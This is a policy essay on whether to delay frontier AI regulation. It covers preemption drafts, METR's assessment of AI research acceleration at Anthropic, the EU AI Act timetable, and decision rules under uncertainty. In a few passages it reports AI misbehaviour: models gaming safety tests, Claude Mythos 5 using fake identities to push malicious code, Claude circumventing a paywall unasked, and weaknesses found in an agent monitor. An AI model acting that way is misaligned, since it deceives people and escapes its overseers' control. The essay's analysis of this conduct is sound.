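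Proposals in 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

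By September, senators were negotiating a much stronger bill instead of waiting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In return for a single set of national rules, supporters of preemption were now willing to discuss a power that Ball had warned against.

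Neither draft had become law by the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. The outgoing Republican-led Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, and Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills from January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants "enforceable guardrails today" and a longer-term framework to follow (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority*, 2026). His plan would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make them liable for the risks they create.

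In December 2026, the state laws remain in force, the federal government is still trying to weaken them, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Any bill the new Congress passes will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Federal regulation may therefore be delayed for some time yet, even though most of the Senate's negotiators no longer defend waiting as a policy.

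## Will the evidence arrive in time to act on it?

Waiting to regulate helps only if new information comes early enough for a government to use it. Long before anyone drafted AI laws, scholars of technology had reasons to doubt that it would.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

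His example was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from the roads. The dust was a real nuisance, and tarring the roads got rid of it. Nobody at the time could have made a confident case for limiting exhaust fumes or traffic, and by the time that was possible, people had built cities around the car.

The Collingridge dilemma is partly an argument against early rules, though people often cite it in favour of them, because a new technology's effects are hard to predict. A government that had rushed to regulate cars in 1906, for example, would have regulated the dust they raised. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and actively looking for signs that they were wrong.

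Controlling a technology after it is in wide use is usually expensive but possible. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the United States started to remove it in the 1970s, when millions of cars ran on leaded petrol. The removal took about two decades, but it worked. Superintelligence might be an exception, because a system that can resist correction can't be brought under control later, however much we spend.

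### The evidence dilemma

Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, while the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about speed. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments therefore risk acting too early or too late.

The report was soon out of date. In February it listed gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which are set for school pupils, among the notable advances of the past year. Before the end of 2026, a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. More than 100 experts guided the report, and few governments are likely to keep up with AI progress any better.

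More time does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after the model is released to the public. If this continues, a government that waits two years for many more test results may find them less reliable than today's.

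In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof of harm, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislature that insisted on such proof would be requiring stronger evidence than these companies did. It might have some reason to, since a company can drop a safeguard much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

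### The case for evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes several strong calls for evidence before regulation, then argues against them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of that kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

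The investor Martin Casado would keep existing law until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond what people could do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the view of AI as normal technology, go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*: "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful". They say there are no past data to calibrate such estimates.

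Casado is right to ask for a comparison with existing tools, because a rule for AI can't prevent harm that people would do just as easily with a search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is an equally good reason to distrust Irving's estimate of 50% and Ball's of 0.01%. If nobody can estimate the danger, a legislature can't be sure that it is small enough to ignore.

### Why a high bar of proof hides some risks

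*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that policy needs evidence. It objects to setting the standard of evidence so high that policymakers see only some of the risks. The evidence available to them depends on which problems researchers choose to study and what companies choose to publish.

Some evidence is missing because companies keep it to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the choices that led to it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opponent could use the document in court. This is partly why a regulator who asks for documented risks may find few.

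Other evidence is missing because the harm is hard to measure or hasn't happened yet. Researchers can easily catch a model making openly prejudiced remarks, but subtler prejudices in its associations often remain after developers fix the obvious ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Loss of control over superintelligence would be unprecedented, and the early signs would probably appear inside a company. This makes it close to the worst case for anyone who relies only on existing evidence.

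Casper and his colleagues' main historical parallel is tobacco. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it caused the disease. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

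*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* prints the doctor's words beside a 1990 argument against climate action and the 2024 letter from Lofgren and her colleagues, and invites readers to guess which is which. The comparison is effective but proves little, because somebody resisting a false alarm would use the same words, and the paper's examples (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer, the climate) are all alarms that were justified. Saccharin was a false alarm. American law required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener from 1977 until 2000, when Congress dropped it because the tumours found in rats had turned out to be a poor guide to the risk in people.

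Tobacco is also an awkward parallel because cigarette makers denied the danger. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Still, companies in both industries hold much of the best evidence and decide who sees it.

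The paper therefore separates "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing enough can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing knowledge. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

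Its claim that the downside of registration is "practically negligible" is slightly hasty. Ball would say that registration gives an agency its first foothold. Casper and his colleagues answer that tougher rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. But this assumes that the people who receive the information will use it honestly, which Ball doubts.

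But part of the evidence-first camp now supports rules of this kind. After his veto, Newsom convened an expert advisory group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had co-written the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency and incident reporting, and in September Newsom signed a law based largely on those ideas. People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it *restricts* something.

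### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which shortened many forecasts in November, is the best test so far of how evidence about superintelligence arrives. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no money.

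The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year's progress would have taken about two years at the earlier rate.

That figure is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", but said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used to work out their November forecast. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches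 progress in wider abilities.

Someone who studied only released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when one includes models that Anthropic was using internally.

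Readers can't check most of the basis for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. Redacting the bottleneck details does the most damage to public debate, because much of the sceptics' case rests on bottlenecks and the public has to argue about them without some of the best data.

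According to METR, Anthropic said the details it removed could help competitors move faster. That is a sensible reason not to publish them, since a company's methods could shorten everyone's timelines, including those of less careful rivals. But it is a much weaker reason not to share them with a government in confidence. Casper and his colleagues propose giving redacted documents to the public and complete ones to the authorities. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested.

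Even complete access would not have settled the argument. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A government that waits for internal evidence may get it and still have to decide under uncertainty.

Access also depends on the companies' goodwill. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR concedes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be that competitors gain more from knowing the pace of a company's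 research.

Outsiders had less information in August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

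This case also supports optimism about waiting, because better evidence did arrive. In May, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic's February report leaned on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Six months later METR had eleven weeks of internal access, and well-informed people changed their minds when they read the result. That evidence arrived about 13 months after the acceleration seems to have begun, although Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September.

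### Disagreements that may outlast the deadline

In an October 2026 essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving argues that we can't expect to resolve several of the most fundamental debates about the future and safety of AI until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance of human extinction at 50%, which he means partly as a sign of how open those debates are, not as a precise figure. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

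METR's work is a partial counterexample. A year ago, people hotly disputed how much AI speeds up AI research, and there is now a rough answer. But that speedup is already happening, so people can measure it. They can't measure in the same way whether an AI far more capable than any human would try to take control, because no such AI exists to examine, and a weaker one may behave well only because it has no chance of succeeding.

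So a government has to decide which questions its rule depends on. It could tie a rule to the speed of research without settling what goals a superintelligence would have. If it insists on settling that first, Irving is probably right that it will wait too long. But that isn't enough to justify the pause he argues for, because the benefits of a pause are uncertain as long as the danger is still debated.

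### How long rules take

Evidence that arrives before superintelligence is still too late if making a law in response takes longer than the time left. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law in force, has a well-documented timetable.

| Step in the EU AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | – |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
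| Bans on a few uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, after postponement | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, after postponement | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

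The rules that matter most for superintelligence, the duties for general-purpose models, weren't in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the duties began to apply less than three years after its release. Enforcement took another year. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing published in February, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's powers would begin.

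The dates in the last two rows of the table were originally August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, mainly because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states accepted the later dates in May 2026. Ball could fairly cite this as a law passed before its standards were ready. Supporters of early rules can reply that if standards take this long even with a statutory deadline, it would be rash to wait for a warning before starting on them.

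Narrower laws are quicker. California's transparency law for frontier developers was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. But it was the second attempt, and the process took almost two years if counted from the introduction of the first bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

Executive orders are even faster, but less durable. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave companies 90 days to begin reporting on their largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule it had proposed.

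Enforcing a rule also requires people who can tell whether a company is complying. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and the institute that grew out of it published its first test results on leading models in May 2024. Thirteen months is fast for a new public body, and this one had the prime minister's backing as well as the money. METR, which already had the staff, needed only eleven weeks at Anthropic. Most of the delay comes from building the team, which a government can do before deciding what the team should enforce.

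The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun around October 2025, and METR's assessment appeared in November 2026. If a legislature had introduced a bill that week and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect in November 2027, about 25 months after the acceleration began. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by then or very soon after. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, the same law would take effect more than a decade before it.

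Whether the evidence comes in time therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives, which nobody knows. Defenders of waiting can't avoid that uncertainty by promising to act on the evidence, because they can keep the promise only if superintelligence arrives late enough for them to act first.

### Would a serious incident produce good law?

Some people expect a frightening incident to prompt action where reports can't. The incidents of 2026 are a first, rather weak test of that expectation. Bot Mutiny lists two that Anthropic disclosed. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. During an internal project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia, though nobody had asked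 it to. Anthropic said Claude had not accessed individual voter records.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about a separate incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with evidence of similar risks across the industry. That month, senators were negotiating the bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, but Congress had passed nothing by December. This outcome doesn't support a plan that relies on a rapid response to near misses, though it doesn't prove indifference either, because two or three months is a short time for any legislature.

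In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, the campaigner Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months. He thinks lobbying the federal government is among the most promising routes only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one happens in the next six months. Otherwise he would concentrate on California and the companies.

Governments may also not hear about the incidents that should alarm them. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. That month it also published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems.

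Legislatures can pass laws quickly after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. By the following June, Congress had passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress could move that fast because it had been considering a bill to strengthen the drug laws since 1933.

Legislating quickly works less well without such preparation. After a run of dog attacks in 1991, the British Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act within about three months, banning several types of dog. Critics have cited the Act as an example of bad drafting ever since, partly because many dangerous dogs belong to none of the banned types.

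A disaster creates the votes to pass a law, but regulation also needs a tested draft, trained inspectors and technical standards, which a disaster doesn't provide. It also draws attention to whatever has just gone wrong, so a law passed after an AI-assisted cyberattack might do little about automated research. Even people who would rather wait for an incident therefore have reason to want the drafting and hiring done beforehand. If something terrible happened next spring, Congress would probably start from the Senate's September draft, including any mistakes in it.

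## How should one choose when the probabilities themselves are in doubt?

Judging how harmful a delay would be, or when waiting is worthwhile, requires a probability that AI will do grave harm, and estimates run from Ball's 0.01% to Irving's 50%. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody knows which estimate to trust. These rules can lead to different policies even when applied to the same numbers.

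### Comparing the decision rules

Suppose a government can wait, adopt light rules or adopt strict ones, and superintelligence may arrive early, in the middle of the credible range or late. The first three columns of numbers below show illustrative losses from both AI and the rules. If superintelligence arrives early, rules have little time to work, so even strict ones leave a large loss. If it arrives late, strict rules will have held back a useful technology for decades, while a government that waited will have had time to regulate with better knowledge.

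| Policy | Early | Middle | Late | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss, equal weights | Expected loss, weights of 1%, 4% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 12.1 |
| Light rules | 80 | 15 | 12 | 80 | 20 | 35.7 | 12.8 |
| Strict rules | 60 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 41.7 | 39.6 |

A government that follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it chooses strict rules, whose worst loss is 60, compared with 80 for light rules and 100 for waiting. It would still choose strict rules if their loss in a late arrival rose from 40 to 79, but if their loss in an early arrival rose from 60 to 81, it would switch to light rules. An optimist could instead compare only the best outcomes (maximax), which favours waiting.

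Minimax regret is a method of choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any of the policies would have produced for the same arrival time. If superintelligence arrives early, the best result is 60 and waiting yields 20, so waiting has a regret of 40. For early, middle and late arrival, the regrets are 40, 25 and 0 for waiting, 20, 0 and 2 for light rules, and 0, 10 and 30 for strict rules. A government using this method would choose light rules, whose largest regret is 20. If strict rules lost only 29 in a late arrival, their largest regret would fall to 19 and the government would choose them instead.

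The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a total ban is added, with losses of 45, 60 and 90. Its largest regret is 80, so minimax regret rules it out. But the ban has the smallest loss if superintelligence arrives early, which raises the largest regret from light rules to 35. The largest regret from strict rules is still 30, so the government now chooses strict rules. An official who wanted strict rules could therefore get them by listing a ban that nobody intends to adopt. Many decision theorists count this against minimax regret. Anyone who uses it should at least leave out options that the government couldn't carry out.

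The government finds each policy's expected loss by multiplying its loss for each arrival date by the chance of that date, then adding the results. With equal chances, light rules do best. With chances of 1%, 4% and 95%, waiting does best, but only narrowly. Light rules would do best again if they lost 11 instead of 12 in a late arrival. With the original losses, waiting does best only if the chance of a late arrival is above roughly 92%. Strict rules do best whenever the chance of an early arrival is above about 58%. If "early" means before 2028, Lifland and colleagues put that chance at 35 to 65%, a range that extends both below and above 58%.

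A person with no basis for assigning probabilities has no reason to think them equal, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *We simply do not know* (2024), so giving each date the same weight is not a neutral choice. Equal weights also make the result depend on how we divide up the future, even when nothing about the world changes. If we split "late" into "late" and "very late", with the same losses in both, and give each of the four dates 25%, light rules still come first, but waiting now beats strict rules, with an expected loss of 40 against 41.25.

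A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide. Sunstein points out that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing more. A cheap reporting requirement for AI might pass a test like this, but a strict rule almost certainly won't, because its credible effects range from preventing a catastrophe to delaying cures for decades.

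### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges the versions from weak to strong. Under the weak version, found in the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and campaigners issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

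Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the law professor Richard Stewart. The last column adds a possible equivalent for AI.

| Version | What it requires when harm is uncertain | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Regulators may act without proof of harm | Incident reporting before any catastrophe |
| Margin of safety | Regulators keep the activity well below the level at which harm appears | A limit on abilities, set below the known danger |
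| Best available technology | Operators use the best safeguards unless they show that there is no appreciable risk | Compulsory state-of-the-art safeguards |
| Prohibitory | Nobody may proceed without showing that there is no appreciable risk | A ban until developers demonstrate safety |

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle as truisms, though useful ones against people who demand certainty. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for proof that AI is dangerous. It doesn't help a government choose between light and strict rules, because the Rio Declaration's wording covers only cost-effective measures, and people disagree about which ones those are.

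Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. Regulation, inaction and every step in between create risks, so someone who must avoid all risks has no option left. A strong principle forbids building superintelligence because it might kill people. It also forbids delaying superintelligence because, as Bostrom argues, people might die whom it could have saved. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as a machine turning on its makers, which is easier to picture than a cancer drug arriving ten years late.

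*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong form as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. If companies bear it, they have a reason to research the dangers of their own products. This matters for AI because companies hold most of the evidence. A burden that companies can meet is also not a ban, so the paralysis Sunstein warns of need not follow. But nobody has worked out what would count as showing that a superintelligence is safe. Until somebody does, a duty to show it would amount to a ban, and supporters would have to defend it as one.

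### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, still considers maximin a bad general rule for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off, but he now finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that it outweighs its small probability, so ordinary cost–benefit analysis may favor the same choice. The third arises when nobody can assign probabilities, and the fourth when very bad outcomes are more probable than usual.

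His 2024 article builds on an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You know nothing about the odds. Most people would choose B, and Gardiner explains why with three conditions he takes from John Rawls. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the extra gains from the riskier option, and could hardly accept its worst outcome.

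AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. The second condition is harder to meet, because he accepts that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A reporting duty easily meets this condition because it delays nothing, but a ban on superintelligence does not, at least for anyone who shares Bostrom's hopes.

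Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest danger. Sunstein replies that this wrongly assumes people know the danger is slight. He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say that a probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 5%.

He also imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many ordinary dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and leave nothing for dangers that are very likely to arrive. He therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is and what people give up by avoiding it. In the table, choosing strict rules over light ones reduces the loss by 20 if superintelligence arrives early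 and increases it by 10 or 28 otherwise. That may be worthwhile if a loss of 80 means extinction and 60 means a disaster that people recover from, but probably not if both are just large sums of money.

Sunstein ends by endorsing strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". Excessive precaution is easier to accept when it means evaluation teams than when it means a ban that keeps a cure from millions of patients. People who want to delay AI rules also dispute that waiting to learn more is imprudent.

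In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He rejects a wait-and-see approach. He also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk of extinction. He proposes breaking that risk into parts that have precedents, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying them. The precedents are that machines already beat people at chess and Go, AI systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

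The precedents are a reason to take the danger seriously, but Tokson's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If experts can estimate the risk well enough to guide policy, the government can calculate an expected loss and doesn't need maximin. If they can't, multiplying several guesses won't help much. Maximin would also commit him to much more than SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill he praises as a small step. On the illustrative numbers it leads to strict rules, and it may lead to a ban if that is one of the options and could prevent the worst outcome.

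### Fat tails

Expected loss can fail as a guide when the possible harm has no clear upper limit, because the total may be infinite. The result depends on whether the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow. Suppose each disaster on a list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is a hundred times less likely than the one before, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail if the probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

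In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that ignorance fattens the tails of a probability distribution, meaning that it makes extreme outcomes more probable in our estimates. Such outcomes are too rare for people to learn much about them from experience. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, someone who estimates its width from limited data must allow for error in that estimate, which produces a fat tail. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to put something like a price on the end of civilisation, and the answer depends heavily on that price.

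His example was a rough 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries, figures he called wildly uncertain. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable nightmares, but his intuition was that climate change was by far the most worrying. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature. By that standard, superintelligence looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, since nobody has any record of it.

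William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft reply by the economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, showed how much the theorem assumes. Let c be consumption, and let its value to people be c^(1−α)/(1−α), where a higher α (always above 1 here) means more aversion to risk. Suppose that, near zero, the probability density of c is proportional to c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected value is finite only if:

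k + 2 − α > 0

With α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With α at 3.5 and k at 1, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

Nordhaus thought the second assumption absurd when taken literally. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumptions would imply that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks that are ruinously expensive to remove, so Nordhaus would treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

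He also noticed that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not influence what a government does. The same is true of AI harms that no rule can prevent.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the tail overwhelms everything else, though he agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important. For climate change, he could estimate an upper limit from the geological record and check how bad past economic disasters had been. There is no such record for superintelligence, but the harm to people alive today still has a limit because, at worst, everyone dies, a loss of about $8 quadrillion at $1 million a life. Counting future generations as well makes the figure far larger, and the answer then depends heavily on how one values people who don't yet exist.

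### Would a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

High stakes can make up for low probabilities. Waiting won in the table under the weights of 1%, 4% and 95%. But if every loss in the early column were more than 135 times as large, strict rules would win, even with only a 1% chance of an early arrival. If the losses were large enough, strict rules would win even if that chance were one in a billion.

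Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger threatens to use magic to torture a trillion people unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but he can always name a larger number, and if you follow expected value strictly, you may eventually pay. In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, a policy analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns AI policymakers against this reasoning. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that someone can defend almost any spending on precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the costs of too much precaution, as Thierer also says, are hard to see.

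One answer is that most people who worry about AI aren't relying on tiny chances. The median estimates in surveys of researchers, 5 to 10%, are far higher than the risks people routinely insure against. Even 0.01% is much larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. A 0.01% chance of losing $8 quadrillion would be an expected loss of $800 billion, which is a good reason to consider cheap rules, though not to accept every expensive one.

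Gardiner answers with a threshold that admits only realistic threats. Weitzman objected to cut-offs of this kind because analysts choose them arbitrarily and then treat a small, vague probability as exactly zero. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) similarly warns that ignoring catastrophes nobody can quantify may seriously skew a cost–benefit analysis. Still, even an inexact threshold can exclude the mugger, who has offered no evidence and no mechanism. Evidence about AI is incomplete, but METR has measured an acceleration in AI research, and companies' own tests have failed to rule out that AI could help with biological weapons.

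Sunstein calls vast benefits with tiny probabilities "miracles" and treats them as the counterpart of worst cases. If a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will destroy humanity justified stopping it, a one-in-a-billion chance that only AI could save humanity from something else would justify speeding it up. When the probabilities are that small, nobody can say which is larger or whether a particular rule raises or lowers them, so a government can't decide what to do from the size of the stakes alone.

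Sarma and colleagues nevertheless want security measures to be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that a government unprepared for a dangerous ability would suffer much more harm than one that built evaluation capacity too early. They also warn that this kind of asymmetry can justify almost anything. Relying on it is much safer here because an evaluation team has a known and limited budget, while the potential losses from a slowdown have no such limit.

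### Robust decision making

All the rules so far take the list of policies as fixed. Robust decision making (RDM) is a way of improving the list. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper began developing it at RAND in the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and the transition of eastern European countries from communism to markets. With Steven Bankes, they set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for actions that do a reasonable job, compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes about. The method has four steps:

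1. Analysts build a computer model and generate thousands of futures by varying everything they are unsure about. For AI, this might include the arrival date, the lead time of a rule and how much harm it averts. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is.
2. They run each candidate policy through all the futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. An algorithm looks for short descriptions that cover most of the failures, such as "arrival before 2029 and a lead time above two years".
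4. They revise the policies to deal with those conditions, then run the test again.

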